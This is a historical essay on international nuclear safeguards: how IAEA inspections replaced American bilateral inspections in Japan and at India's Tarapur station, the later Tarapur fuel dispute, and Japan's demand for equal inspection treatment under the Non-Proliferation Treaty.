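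In 1967 ten of the Agency's inspectors did enter an American reprocessing plant, for an exercise at West Valley, New York. The commercial plant was reprocessing ten tons of used fuel from the Yankee power station, and the inspectors accounted for all but 0.3 percent of the nuclear material. West Valley was the kind of civil plant that Smyth had told Hosmer to expect, and the visit posed no threat to military secrets.

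### How the inspector rules protected the host

The Board brought its rules for inspectors into effect in June 1961. *The Agency's Inspectorate* (IAEA, 1961) describes them as a guide for negotiators, with no legal force until an agreement adopted them. The 1963 agreement adopted most of them, making those rules binding on both Japan and the United States.

The host government's main protection was its right to refuse an inspector, which Japan had lacked under the 1958 agreement. The IAEA's director general had to send the government each proposed inspector's name, nationality and grade, with written evidence of his qualifications, and consult further if the government wished. The government then had thirty days to answer. If it refused, the director general had to propose someone else.

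The right to reject individual inspectors should have reassured governments that feared inspectors from hostile countries, though perhaps not fully. Rejecting a neighbour's national could cause offence, and a government that rejected inspectors often would have to defend itself before the Board. Friendly governments never faced this problem with American inspectors.

Under the IAEA's rule, a host got a week's notice of a routine inspection, less than the roughly three weeks that American embassies had usually given. For a special inspection after an incident, the Agency could give as little as 24 hours. But the host had a right to the Agency's notice, whereas the American notice was a courtesy that Washington could have withdrawn.

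The host could send escorts, as Japan already could under the 1958 agreement, provided they did not delay the inspectors. It could also choose how the inspectors travelled, and they had to cause as little inconvenience as possible. The Agency had to tell the host what it found, and a government that disagreed could submit its own report to the Board. Under a bilateral agreement, a recipient that disputed an American finding had to argue with the government that had made it.

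In return, inspectors had the broad access the Statute gave them. The government had to tell them exactly where the safeguarded material was and direct its staff to cooperate.

A week's notice gave a state time to hide small things or tidy up records, but it was much harder to disguise what a large reactor had been doing for months, especially since inspectors could compare the accounts with the fuel. According to Fischer, the Board also insisted that inspectors be full-time employees of the Agency, not officials on loan from their own governments. This made it harder to argue that an inspector was working for a foreign state, although each inspector was still a citizen of some country.

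The 1963 agreement went further than the general rules on secrecy and cost. The Agency could not publish what it learned or pass it to any government without the consent of the state concerned. The United States would receive the inventory every three months, but would no longer see everything that an inspector saw in a Japanese laboratory. In 1958 Japan had accepted only a promise that American inspectors would not misuse what they learned. Its commercial secrets were now much better protected, at least from the United States, the country most likely to sell competing reactors. The Agency also paid all its own expenses, including any transport and lodging that Japan provided.

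Japan was also protected if the Agency altered its system, because the changes would apply only if the parties agreed. This improved on the open-ended promise Japan had made over JRR-3, but Japan still had to obey certain Board decisions at once, even while disputing them.

### Why Japan went first

According to Fischer, Japan proposed at the Agency's General Conference in September 1958 that the Agency take over safeguards under Japan's agreement with the United States. Japan had signed that agreement only three months earlier. The United States agreed that the Agency could take over once it was ready to do the work. Japan, the United States and Canada proposed formal consultations in 1961, and by the time of the congressional hearing in August 1962, the United States had sent the Agency its ideas for a three-party arrangement. So Japan was the first to transfer safeguards to the Agency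 largely because it had asked first, and much of the five-year delay came from the Agency's long struggle to agree on a safeguards system.

Japan's reasons for asking are harder to establish. Its seat on the Board gave it a reason to favour the Agency, as it had over JRR-3, and its government did not share India's view that the system was discriminatory. The transfer also gave Japan several things that the 1958 agreement had not, including a veto over inspectors and a verified American promise. Japan would have inspectors in any case, so it had little to lose by switching to the Agency's.

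Japanese politics probably made the change more attractive. According to Sakamoto's *Reselecting Nuclear Policy* (2017), Hayato Ikeda became prime minister in July 1960, after huge protests against the security treaty with the United States. He wanted the two countries to look like equal partners. For his June 1961 visit to Washington, his officials preferred to talk about world affairs, because discussing the alliance would make the gap in power too obvious. They recommended joining disarmament negotiations partly to raise Japan's international standing. Ikeda and Kennedy agreed on the need for a nuclear test ban with effective inspection.

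Sakamoto writes about weapons and test bans and does not discuss safeguards on reactors, so the connection is only a guess, though a plausible one. A government that was calling for international inspection of the superpowers could hardly object to it at home, and IAEA inspectors were less of a reminder of American power than US inspectors. If this reasoning is right, Japan had a real sovereignty concern, but it was mainly about how its relationship with the United States looked. There is little sign that American inspectors behaved badly in Japan or that Japanese laboratories complained about them.

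### Who followed

In June 1963, three months before the Japanese agreement, the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to the Agency's safeguards and joined the rest of the Board in provisionally extending the system to reactors of any size. The Soviet governor, Vasily Emelyanov, told his startled colleagues that his government had always considered safeguards the Agency's most important task. Fischer thinks the main cause was fear of West Germany's growing nuclear programme. Better relations after the Cuban missile crisis probably helped, as did regret over Soviet help to China, which had become an enemy and was about to test a bomb.

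The Soviet change made later transfers easier, though it did not produce the agreement with Japan, which the parties had been preparing since 1961. Recipients could no longer expect the Soviet bloc to side with them in Vienna against safeguards, and the Agency's system looked less like a Western project. The Board also filled gaps in the system, giving final approval to rules for large reactors in February 1964 and adding reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel fabrication plants in 1968.

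By 30 June 1965, thirteen states had signed transfer agreements with the United States and the Agency, according to *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace*. They were Argentina, Austria, Greece, Iran, Israel, Japan, Norway, the Philippines, Portugal, South Africa, Taiwan (which then held China's seat), Thailand and South Vietnam. At the end of 1964 the United States had 39 civil nuclear agreements in force, including those with Euratom and the Agency, so about a third of its partners had signed transfer agreements in less than two years. Britain had arranged transfers with Japan and Denmark, and the Board approved one between Canada and Japan that September. The Agency had only 14 officials authorised to act as inspectors.

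How quickly inspections moved to the Agency depended a lot on when existing agreements expired. The draft agreement that the United States offered Japan in 1955 had a ten-year term. If other countries had accepted the same term, their agreements were due to expire in about 1965, when Washington could make the Agency's safeguards a condition of renewal. By 30 June 1970, the Board had approved safeguards agreements with 32 states, covering 68 research reactors, 10 power reactors and 4 fuel-cycle plants. That total includes projects that the Agency had supplied and transfers from other suppliers, so it overstates how many countries had moved from American inspectors to the Agency's.

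Several important recipients were slower to move to Agency safeguards. Brazil and Turkey had only promised to do so when their extensions ended. Sweden had said it was ready to discuss transferring the safeguards in both its American and British agreements. India had agreed to accept the Agency's safeguards on its American power station, but only at some suitable time after the plant was running. The six Euratom countries were exempt because they kept their own inspection system. They had some of the largest nuclear programmes of any American partners, so the exemption left a large gap in a policy meant to make safeguards uniform.

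In 1964 the United States opened a little more of its own industry to the Agency. It replaced the practice arrangement of 1962 with a full safeguards agreement that included the Yankee power station in Massachusetts, a privately owned plant that could make more than 100 kilograms of plutonium a year. The Agency could station inspectors in the country permanently and send them to certain plants without warning, which was more than it could do in Japan. American officials could now tell other governments that inspection had not harmed a commercial power station, which was part of what India had asked for in 1960.

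Each transfer covered only what the United States had supplied and the material made from it, so a country could agree to one without welcoming inspection in general. Israel and South Africa were both among the first thirteen. In 1962 and 1963 they had notified the Agency that South Africa was delivering ten tonnes of uranium oxide to Israel. They promised it would be used peacefully but put none of it under safeguards.

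## Tarapur, 1962–1993: India accepts inspection of one power station

In August 1963, little more than three years after rejecting IAEA safeguards, India agreed to admit American inspectors, and later IAEA inspectors, to its first nuclear power station, at Tarapur, north of Bombay. India kept its general objections and got an agreement that did not conflict with them, mainly because Tarapur would burn enriched uranium and India had already offered, in its note of March 1960, to accept inspection of that fuel.

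### What each side needed

Charles Thomas of the State Department told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on 5 September 1963 that India's original specification for Tarapur covered only natural-uranium reactors. An American manufacturer, probably Westinghouse, asked India to consider enriched-uranium designs too, and India agreed as a courtesy. Two American companies then submitted the lowest bids, and a French group submitted the next lowest. India chose General Electric, which offered two boiling-water reactors with a combined electrical output of about 380 megawatts. If India had kept to natural uranium, the two governments would have had to argue about safeguards on the items that India wanted to exempt.

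The Bombay region was short of electricity. It had little hydroelectric potential, lay about 800 miles from the main coalfields, and had to spend scarce foreign currency to burn oil. Imported reactors also cost foreign currency, so India needed credit. The US Agency for International Development (AID) approved a loan of up to $80 million, repayable over 40 years at a yearly fee of 0.75 percent. The AEC offered to spread payment for the first load of fuel over 20 years.

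As part of the loan, AID wanted to approve the General Electric contract and the choice of consulting engineers, visit the site, audit shipments in the field and receive regular progress reports. It also required India to study a power link to a hydroelectric scheme in another state. India took the money, so it evidently did not object to foreign officials checking its work to protect a loan, though it did object to inspectors looking for signs of a bomb programme.

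The United States was trying to persuade its partners to accept the IAEA as inspector, and wanted India to sign because others would then find it harder to refuse. Henry Smyth, who helped negotiate the Tarapur agreement, described India as a leader of the developing countries that had "not always been friendly to safeguards". American officials also hoped that the first power reactors in a developing country would advertise American technology.

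On 19 February 1963 Senator John Pastore, the Joint Committee's chairman, complained to the AEC about a proposal that India give only "sympathetic consideration" to Agency safeguards, which he called pussyfooting. He wrote that the United States should set a precedent now, since it was about to finance the project. Talks with Bhabha resumed in Washington in early March. AID authorised the loan on 28 June, and by the next day the two governments had settled most of the text, which now committed both in principle to bringing in the Agency. AEC commissioner James Ramey later said that the Joint Committee had helped. India's need for credit probably helped too.

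Smyth told the committee that the Indians' objections had mostly been about equipment, which they had asked to exempt in 1960. He thought they also worried generally about inspectors from another country and a possible invasion of sovereignty. He believed they had begun to see that international safeguards were worth more than these "psychological hesitations".

India's bargaining over the Agency's role doesn't fit this account very well. According to Ramey, the United States wanted the Agency to take primary responsibility for inspections. India wanted to leave open the possibility that Americans would keep taking part for a trial period, while the Agency gained experience with large reactors. A government that mainly resented American inspectors would have wanted them gone as soon as possible. India's position is closer to what Farley had said in 1960, that India found the Agency's safeguards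 even less desirable than bilateral ones.

### The agreement of 8 August 1963

The IAEA reproduced the agreement in *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971). The agreement gave American personnel, chosen after consultation with India, "full access" to the station. They could also enter any Indian plant that converted, fabricated or reprocessed the station's fuel while the material was there. India had to report monthly on the fuel and the station's operation.

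The other inspection rights were much like those in Japan's 1958 agreement, as was the American right to demand the equipment and fuel back after a breach. The AEC assured Congress that the safeguards were the same in substance as those in its other power agreements. India's gains were mostly in how the safeguards were described and the reasons given for them.

The main one concerned equipment. In Article VI, India recorded that it accepted safeguards on the reactors only because they would run on American fuel and on plutonium made from it, so the safeguards would "in any case ensue from the safeguards on fuel". The article also notes that the United States took a different view. In a joint press statement in June, both governments pointed out that neither had to give up its principle. India could tell a later seller of natural-uranium reactors that Tarapur was not a precedent.

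The inspection clause also described the visits as mutual, although the plants it names are all in India. It provides for "consultations and periodic exchanges of visits between the Parties" and gives Indian and American personnel the same access, so in practice it gave India a right of access only to its own power station. The United States promised to keep its access to the minimum needed for effective verification, which was a real but vague limit on the inspectors.

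Two other clauses gave India more concrete benefits. In one, the United States guaranteed that it would not use any plutonium it acquired from Tarapur for weapons or other military purposes, and it was willing in principle to let the Agency check this. Japan got a similar promise a few weeks later. The other clause let India withdraw plutonium from safeguards if it put an equal amount of the same type under them. The total under inspection would stay the same, but India could choose which material outsiders saw.

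The agreement covered only Tarapur, while most American power agreements also covered a country's future projects. Any further American station in India would need new terms. CIRUS and the plutonium separation plant at Trombay stayed outside American inspection, unless India sent Tarapur's fuel to Trombay. So India could accept inspectors at Tarapur and still build up plutonium under its "sole control", as Bhabha had recommended to Nehru in 1960.

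In return, India became dependent on one seller. The United States agreed to sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed, up to a net 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235, and India promised to use no other enriched fuel there. India's promise also supported its argument about equipment, because the safeguards followed from the fuel only if all the fuel was American. The arrangement was to last 30 years.

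### American inspectors first, then the Agency

Under Article VIII, the two governments would ask the IAEA to take over inspections once it had rules for large reactors that were "generally consistent" with their own. India could delay the change until the station had reached reliable full-power operation, defined as one year after it first ran for 100 continuous hours at full power, not counting any stoppage of more than four weeks at either reactor. The stated purpose was to avoid disruption during start-up. Ramey told Congress that American inspectors would do the work in the meantime. The delay India had asked for would therefore bring it more American inspections.

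If the two sides could not agree on terms for the Agency, either could end the agreement and the United States could ask for its fuel back. Japan had accepted a similar threat in 1958, but India got more protection. Both governments had to consider the economic effects first, and the United States had to pay for any fuel it recalled and give India enough notice to arrange another source of power. The United States could not use this right until its other partners had widely accepted Agency safeguards or terms like India's.

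India had asked for that last condition because it did not want to be the only country under the Agency's inspection. Smyth thought this was fair, but he made clear to the Indians that Euratom would not count towards wide acceptance, and admitted that this had been a difficult point. India won some protection against unequal treatment among recipients, but the six Euratom countries could go on inspecting themselves.

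The Agency's Board approved the three-party agreement on 25 February 1970, and the parties signed it in Vienna on 27 January 1971. This was years after Japan's transfer in 1963, mostly because of construction and a waiting period. Japan already had reactors to inspect, while General Electric expected to need about 52 months to build Tarapur, and India could then wait at least another year. The Agency's rules for large reactors had been ready since 1964. India may have used its right to wait during the eleven months between the Board's approval and the signing.

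The United States suspended its inspection rights and the Agency took them over, as in Japan's transfer agreement. The Agency could also check any Tarapur plutonium sent to the United States, or a substitute for it. The first inventory listed the two reactors, about 83 tonnes of enriched uranium, and four grams of highly enriched uranium in 68 instruments inside the reactors.

The transfer changed only the inspection rights and India's right to substitute material. The two governments' other rights and duties stayed the same. India still depended on the United States for fuel and still had to agree with it about reprocessing, and the governments later quarrelled over both.

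### The fuel dispute

At the 1963 hearing Senator Albert Gore asked whether the new test ban treaty, which he believed India had already signed, would help keep Tarapur's plutonium out of weapons. Ramey said it would, but added that the ban covered tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. India's test in May 1974 was underground and used plutonium from CIRUS, so it broke neither the test ban nor the Tarapur agreement. It still changed American opinion about whether to supply India at all.

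Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. After a grace period that ended in 1980, the act barred exports of reactor fuel to any country without nuclear-weapon status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty unless it accepted full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities. India refused. In June 1980 two Senate committees held hearings on whether to send India more fuel, which the US Senate published as *The Tarapur Nuclear Fuel Export Issue* (1980).

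In 1963 the United States had promised to sell Tarapur's fuel in exchange for safeguards on the station. It now also wanted safeguards on plants that it had not supplied and that India had deliberately kept out of the agreement. This new condition had little to do with how India was running Tarapur. The 1963 agreement made exports of equipment subject to American law but attached no such condition to the sale of fuel, although it left the detailed terms to a separate contract. India therefore had a good case that the United States was changing the bargain. The United States also had a reasonable reply, which was that Congress had approved help for a peaceful programme, and India's no longer seemed peaceful after it exploded a nuclear device.

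The American ambassador had warned India that a second device would in effect end nuclear cooperation, according to a State Department record of the conversation from Cyrus Vance's time as secretary of state. He insisted that this was not a condition, only a description of opinion in the United States. The distinction made little difference to India, since that opinion could lead the United States to cut off its fuel.

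The two governments also disagreed about the used fuel. India had built a reprocessing plant at Tarapur, and the Indian official Vellodi told the ambassador that the United States had known about the plant and approved of it. Under the 1963 agreement, India could reprocess the fuel in its own plants if both governments determined that safeguards could be effectively applied there. In 1980 the IAEA decided that they could. India argued that this settled the matter, because the IAEA had taken over the American role in 1971.

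*Stopping the Indian Bomb* (1987), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, argues that safeguards at the plant could not be effective, because India could turn separated plutonium into a bomb within weeks, long before the Agency's Board could act on a warning. Measurements at the plant were uncertain by about 10 percent, according to a 1983 news report, and six kilograms of plutonium, about enough for a bomb, were missing.

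The agreements support the US position on who had to decide, because the clause on reprocessing is in Article II and the Agency had taken over only part of Article VI. But the paper's standard for effective safeguards is harder to defend, because it relies partly on "timely warning", a test from later American law. In 1963 the AEC told Congress that India planned to build its own reprocessing plants and that the agreement would permit their use under safeguards. India could fairly complain that the United States had since made this permission much harder to get.

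### France takes over the supply

India warned that a halt in fuel deliveries would breach the agreement and release India from safeguards and its promise of peaceful use. *Stopping the Indian Bomb* says this was probably a bluff, because other suppliers would have imposed even stricter controls. The United States did not test the threat. In 1982 it arranged for France to take over the remaining deliveries, and the first French shipment arrived in May 1983.

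The formal change was small. The United States and India gave up their rights to sell and buy the fuel, and France supplied it under the 1963 agreement. The safeguards and the promise of peaceful use stayed, as did India's 1974 promise to use Tarapur's plutonium only for the station's own needs. The article argues that France was merely carrying out an American contract, and that the United States was probably breaking its own law by cooperating with India through another country. Participants at a meeting described by the Carnegie Endowment (2021) recalled that India informally committed to restraint in return.

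The United States had strong remedies in theory. If India breached the agreement, the United States could demand the return of its fuel and equipment and immediate repayment of the $45.8 million India still owed on the AID loan. If India did not pay, it would be in default on its other AID loans, on which it owed about $2.4 billion. But a working power station could not practically be shipped back, and *Stopping the Indian Bomb* notes that even the used fuel would have taken many years to move, because there were too few shipping casks and the railway to Bombay had limited capacity. The easiest penalty, stopping the supply of new fuel, was also the most likely to make India stop honouring the agreement.

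India's other dealings show how much its position depended on need. In 1976 Canada demanded a promise of peaceful use for other Indian plants, and India accepted an expensive delay to its second reactor at Rajasthan rather than agree. But when it could not run the Rajasthan reactors without imported heavy water, it bought some from the Soviet Union and accepted safeguards with no end date. India would accept strict terms on a particular import, but it resisted much harder when a supplier tried to use one import to control the rest of its programme.

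### What bound India after 1993

The 1963 agreement was due to expire in October 1993. India argued that all its terms would then end, including inspection, the promise of peaceful use and the American say over reprocessing. The State Department held that safeguards had to continue for as long as India had the reactors and the material. *Stopping the Indian Bomb* estimated that Tarapur's used fuel would by then contain about 1,800 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 225 bombs at 8 kilograms each. Only part of the plutonium would be of the grade bomb designers prefer.

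India's reading of the text was more straightforward. Article X provides that the agreement "shall remain in force for a period of thirty (30) years", and it lists no duties that survive expiry. The three parties had also tied the 1971 agreement to the same term, so the Agency's safeguards would lapse as well.

The American argument relied on what the two governments must have meant. Under India's reading, fuel shipped in 1987 could go into the reactor in 1989, come out in 1992, and be cool enough to reprocess just as the safeguards ended. The promise of peaceful use would then have provided almost no protection for the later shipments. *Stopping the Indian Bomb* compares such an agreement to an option contract for weapons and argues that the 30-year limit must have applied only to the supply of fuel.

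Papers printed with the 1963 hearing support this. The AEC told Congress that the 30 years consisted of construction time plus 25 years of fuel supply. That same month it reported that an agreement with the Philippines had just expired, but that the safeguards on the reactor and fuel already supplied had a "continuing effect". So American officials believed in 1963 that safeguards could outlast an agreement. But they also had the Philippine government acknowledge this and promise to keep to the terms until a new agreement was in force. The Tarapur agreement contains no such acknowledgement from India, and it would have been much easier to get one in 1963, before India had the reactors.

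The dispute ended without either side conceding the legal point. According to Ramachandran (2005), *Indo-US Nuclear Agreement and IAEA Safeguards*, India placed all the nuclear material at Tarapur under a new agreement with the IAEA, dated 1 March 1994, after its agreement with the United States expired. Because India had requested this itself, it could accept the inspectors without admitting that the United States still had a right to demand them. The practical result for the plutonium at Tarapur was close to what Washington had wanted.

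The episode made a lasting impression in India. Ramachandran, who favoured accepting more inspection in return for access to foreign fuel, still wanted India to negotiate a way out of safeguards on the reactors it had built itself. He cited the Tarapur fuel supply as an example of how a change in American domestic policy could undo an agreement. India had kept the plant open to inspectors while its supplier withdrew, so it had reason to think accepting inspection did not guarantee the fuel.

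### The agreement of 2009

By 2005 India had nuclear weapons but was short of uranium. It still counted as a non-nuclear state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had never signed. In July that year it agreed with the United States to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and put the civilian plants under IAEA safeguards. The United States promised to seek changes to its own law and to international export rules so that India could buy fuel and reactors without accepting full-scope safeguards.

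India first asked for the same treatment as the nuclear-armed states. As Ramachandran explains, those states offer the Agency a list of civilian plants, the Agency inspects a few, and the state can withdraw a plant for national security reasons. The United States had listed 245 facilities, and since 1981 the Agency had inspected only 19 of them, never more than five in a year. American officials refused India such an arrangement. Ramachandran thought his government was more interested in the status of a nuclear-armed state than in the fuel.

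The result was the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009). The Board approved it on 1 August 2008, India signed it in February 2009, and it took effect on 11 May 2009. The first addition to the list of safeguarded plants came that November. The IAEA (2008) told the Board that the agreement could also, at India's request, replace the separate safeguards agreements for individual plants.

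The preamble refers to India's "sovereign and inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear research and calls for "due observance" of its sovereign rights. The operative clauses let India decide when conditions were right to declare its civilian plants, and choose which ones to offer by its "sole determination". The Agency could not interfere with material or technology that India had developed independently, and it had to protect commercial secrets and keep inspections to the minimum needed. These terms met much of the sovereignty objection.

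In 1960 India had objected to discrimination and called for a system that inspected every country equally. In 2005 it wanted instead to join the countries whose weapons plants were exempt. It largely succeeded, because its military programme stayed outside the agreement. But unlike the recognised nuclear-armed states, it could not move safeguarded material back into that programme, and the agreement did not require any supplier to accept inspection in return. India also gave up its earlier position on hardware by accepting safeguards on whole plants and imported equipment.

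Tarapur's influence is clearest in the passages on fuel. India recorded that it accepted safeguards on the basis of "reliable, uninterrupted and continuous access" to fuel from companies in several countries. It also expected support for a fuel reserve large enough to guard against a cut-off during the life of its reactors. If foreign supplies failed, India could keep the reactors running by taking "corrective measures", a term the preamble does not define. The Agency could inspect fuel that reached India but had no power to make suppliers sell it.

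## Japan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1967–1977: the demand for equal treatment

After the 1963 transfer, most of the inspectors who came to Japan worked for the IAEA instead of the country that had sold Japan its reactors. But Japan still had to let inspectors in, while the nuclear-armed states mostly did not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, made this difference part of international law. As the Japanese Foreign Ministry explains on its treaty page, the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those states were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Article III requires every other party to accept IAEA safeguards, but the treaty does not require the five to accept any.

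The treaty also widened the inspections. The IAEA explained in 1971 that it had previously checked particular installations or quantities of material, mostly imports. States without nuclear weapons now had to accept full-scope safeguards, which covered their entire peaceful nuclear programmes. This added little in Japan, where almost all nuclear material was already under IAEA safeguards through agreements with suppliers. Japan's complaint was mainly about its competitors. Fischer, in *Nuclear Safeguards* (2007), writes that Japan and West Germany saw inspection of their rivals' nuclear industries as the only way to compete on equal terms.

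### "The same inspection procedures"

Takeo Miki, Japan's foreign minister, put the demand for equal treatment to the American ambassador in April 1967, and on 8 May he raised it in Tokyo with William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to the State Department record, Miki had already told the Soviet embassy that nuclear and non-nuclear countries should be subject to the same inspection procedures.

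Foster said he had tried hard to persuade the Soviet Union to accept this idea and failed. Moscow had accepted inspection in Antarctica and outer space, but was still "violently opposed" to it on Soviet territory. The United States itself wanted Soviet agreement because inspectors at civil plants would set a precedent for checking later disarmament treaties. Foster also told Miki in confidence that the United States and Britain had offered to open their peaceful nuclear activities to the IAEA. Miki wanted to announce this, but Foster asked him to say only that the idea was under consideration, since some members of Congress opposed it.

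Miki suggested that the non-nuclear countries press the point together, and Foster encouraged him. Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, was due in Tokyo that week, and Miki hoped to get him to sign a joint statement on equal inspection. West Germany, whose plants were inspected by Euratom, feared industrial espionage if the IAEA took over. Foster answered that a government could reject individual inspectors, and that instruments could do some of their work.

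In September Japan also asked both superpowers to apply safeguards to nuclear material and not to facilities, and to ensure that safeguards did not hold back a country's economic and technological development. India had asked for the same exemption for equipment in 1960, but Japan, unlike India, accepted checks on natural uranium, so its version restricted inspectors much less.

### The American and British offers

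President Lyndon Johnson announced the American offer on 2 December 1967, saying the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". Once safeguards applied under the treaty, the IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". The United States had offered four reactors for inspection in 1960, but Johnson's offer extended to privately owned power stations and to plants that made or reprocessed their fuel. President Jimmy Carter wrote in his *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement* (1978) that the offer was meant to show that safeguards would not put any nation at a commercial disadvantage.

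Britain made a similar offer two days later. Hansard (1967), the official record of Parliament, shows that the minister Frederick Mulley offered access with exclusions only for national security. A member of Parliament pointed out that Johnson had named about 80 American reactors and asked for a British list, but Mulley said that would have to come later. He thought France was unlikely to make the same offer, and he could give no assurance about the Soviet Union or China.

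These offers answered part of Japan's complaint. If American plants had to admit inspectors and keep the same records, inspection would not favour American companies. But the offers were voluntary, and the national security exclusion left much of the American and British programmes closed to inspectors. The United States also took its offer to the IAEA in November 1972 on the assumption that its competitors, Japan and West Germany, would undergo equivalent inspections.

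The Japanese government was fairly satisfied with the treaty. The Foreign Ministry's *How Our Claim was Incorporated into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1969) goes through Japan's requests one by one and counts equal safeguards as the only one the treaty had not met, because of the Soviet Union's "stubborn refusal". Even on safeguards, the ministry thought the American and British offers were a considerable success. But it wrote this less than four months before Japan signed, so it had a reason to make the negotiations look successful.

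India refused to sign the treaty. According to IDSA's *NPT@50*, India abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed it on 12 June 1968, objecting that safeguards did not apply to everyone, that only non-nuclear states had to give up peaceful explosions, and that the nuclear powers had no deadline for disarming. Two months earlier, Indian ambassador Husain's top-secret note *NPT and Security Assurances* (1968) had called the American and British offers largely "illusory", because anything could be hidden under the guise of a weapons programme. But it advised India to mention inspection only lightly, since pressing the issue would mainly embarrass the Soviet Union.

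### From the nuclear powers to Euratom

Japan also compared itself with the Euratom countries, including West Germany, which still inspected themselves. If they kept this arrangement under the treaty, Japan would be at a disadvantage even among states without nuclear weapons. On 10 May 1968 Japan's ambassador, Tsuruoka, told a UN committee that all states without nuclear weapons should come under "international safeguards of identical standards", including those with a regional system. He also wanted safeguards simplified and mechanised as far as practicable. Australia's UN mission cabled excerpts from his speech to its Department of External Affairs (1968).

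According to The Japan Times, declassified papers show that Japan was still arguing for equality with the nuclear-armed states in 1969, but met strong American resistance and asked to be treated like Euratom instead. The change was probably less sudden than this suggests, since Tsuruoka had already raised Euratom the year before. Japan had been making both demands and kept the one it could win. The IAEA could grant parity with Euratom without Soviet or American inspectors giving up anything, and doing so left the distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear states unchanged.

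Japan signed the treaty on 3 February 1970. The government said that day that it would look closely at its safeguards agreement with the IAEA before ratifying. It said the agreement must not put Japan at a substantial disadvantage compared with other parties, especially the Euratom countries. Japan's signature therefore gave the Agency a reason to make its terms acceptable. Fischer points out that the treaty would have been worth little without Japan and West Germany.

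The IAEA's Board approved a model agreement for the treaty in 1971. The model kept human inspections to a minimum to reduce the opportunities for industrial espionage. Inspectors would check nuclear material only in plants that the government had declared, and on routine visits they could go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance. Japan's foreign ministry believed the model fully reflected its position.

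Euratom lost its monopoly on inspecting its members because the Soviet Union, still worried about West Germany, would not let the Western Europeans inspect only one another. In April 1973 the IAEA, Euratom and Euratom's non-nuclear members agreed to combine their inspections. That November the IAEA agreed in principle to inspect Japan by the same methods and to the same extent, provided that Japan built up a national inspection system to match Euratom's. Japan got equal treatment partly because Euratom had to accept more inspection, and partly because Japan agreed to strengthen its own inspections.

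### Six years between signing and ratifying

Japan did not ratify until June 1976, and safeguards were only one reason for the delay. In July 1969 the Japanese ambassador in Washington advised his minister against signing early (Shimoda, 1969, *Issues concerning the Signing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*). He said Japan's caution had already helped it win a seat at the Geneva disarmament talks, and he thought the superpowers would pay less attention to Japan once it signed. He did not want nuclear weapons, but believed that Japan and West Germany could use their freedom of action to make the nuclear powers disarm.

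Domestic politics also mattered. In 1973 Japan kept a promise of early ratification out of a joint statement with President Nixon, citing opposition from some lawmakers in the ruling party, according to The Japan Times' *Japan refused to promise NPT passage in '73 statement with U.S* (2008). Some opponents wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, and the government took this view seriously enough to prepare a rebuttal, pointing out that Japan could withdraw from the treaty in an emergency. It is hard to tell how much of the resistance was about inspectors, because a politician who wanted to keep the nuclear option could object to unequal safeguards without revealing that motive.

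Some people also objected to the safeguards themselves. According to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Outline of Arguments For and Against Japan's NPT Ratification* (1974), a Professor Nozawa of the Tokyo Institute of Technology argued that inspections would leak industrial secrets and hinder the industry. The ministry replied that safeguards under the treaty would be simpler than those Japan already had and would protect secrets better. The nuclear industry, whose secrets were at stake, wanted Japan to join because it expected a steadier supply of fuel.

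Japan's choice of reactors made fuel a pressing concern. Akiyama (2017), in *America's Nuclear Nonproliferation Order and Japan-US Relations*, explains that after one British reactor, Japanese power companies turned to American designs, which increased their dependence on the United States. From 1971, American enrichment contracts let the US government stop deliveries that conflicted with its duties under the treaty. Nozawa thought Japan's supply would be safe even outside the treaty, and he had some grounds for this, because the treaty let members sell fuel to non-members if the fuel was under IAEA safeguards, as Japan's already was. But the contracts left the United States to decide when to stop deliveries, and Japan bought most of its enriched uranium there.

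By January 1975 Japan's foreign ministry wanted to ratify the treaty soon. *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1975), an internal ministry paper, concedes that it was "an unequal Treaty that discriminates between nuclear and non-nuclear weapons states". The ministry nevertheless thought the treaty served Japan's interests, since more nuclear-armed countries would be dangerous and Japan needed foreign fuel and technology. It also thought that India's nuclear test the year before had made non-proliferation more urgent, and that staying outside the treaty might bring further disadvantages. The ministry still considered the treaty discriminatory but no longer saw that as reason enough to stay out.

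### Two teams of inspectors

Japan and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) signed their safeguards agreement on 4 March 1977, and it took effect on 2 December. The preamble to the IAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1977) restates the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule that states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards. The agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use in Japan, whichever country supplied it, and lasts as long as Japan remains a party to the treaty.

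Japan had to keep its own accounts of nuclear material and verify them independently of the plants' operators. The Agency had to check this national system's findings, partly through its own measurements. The two sides divided each plant into areas and recorded what went into and out of each one. After a physical count, they could compare the amount present with the recorded amount. The Agency then had to state how much material was unaccounted for and how accurate that figure was.

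A protocol to the same *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the International Atomic Energy Agency* sets out how the two teams work together:

- Japan collects reports from the operators, keeps central accounts and sends the Agency a monthly report of changes.
- Japan plans its inspections in cooperation with the Agency and tells it in advance how many items there are to inspect, of what type and with what contents. The Agency uses this to decide which inspections to attend.
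- Both teams inspect at the same time. Where this is enough for the Agency's purposes, its inspectors watch the Japanese inspectors work instead of repeating the measurements.
- The Agency's inspectors can do other work themselves if the detailed arrangements provide for it, or if something unforeseen makes it essential and urgent.
- Japan hands over its working papers from joint inspections and its reports on the others.

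The protocol also entitles Japan to treatment "not less favourable" than other states or groups of states receive, which gave Japan the parity with Euratom it had asked for. This treatment depended on Japan keeping its national system as independent and effective as theirs. Japan later assigned data handling, inspection work and sample analysis to a designated organisation, the Nuclear Material Control Center.

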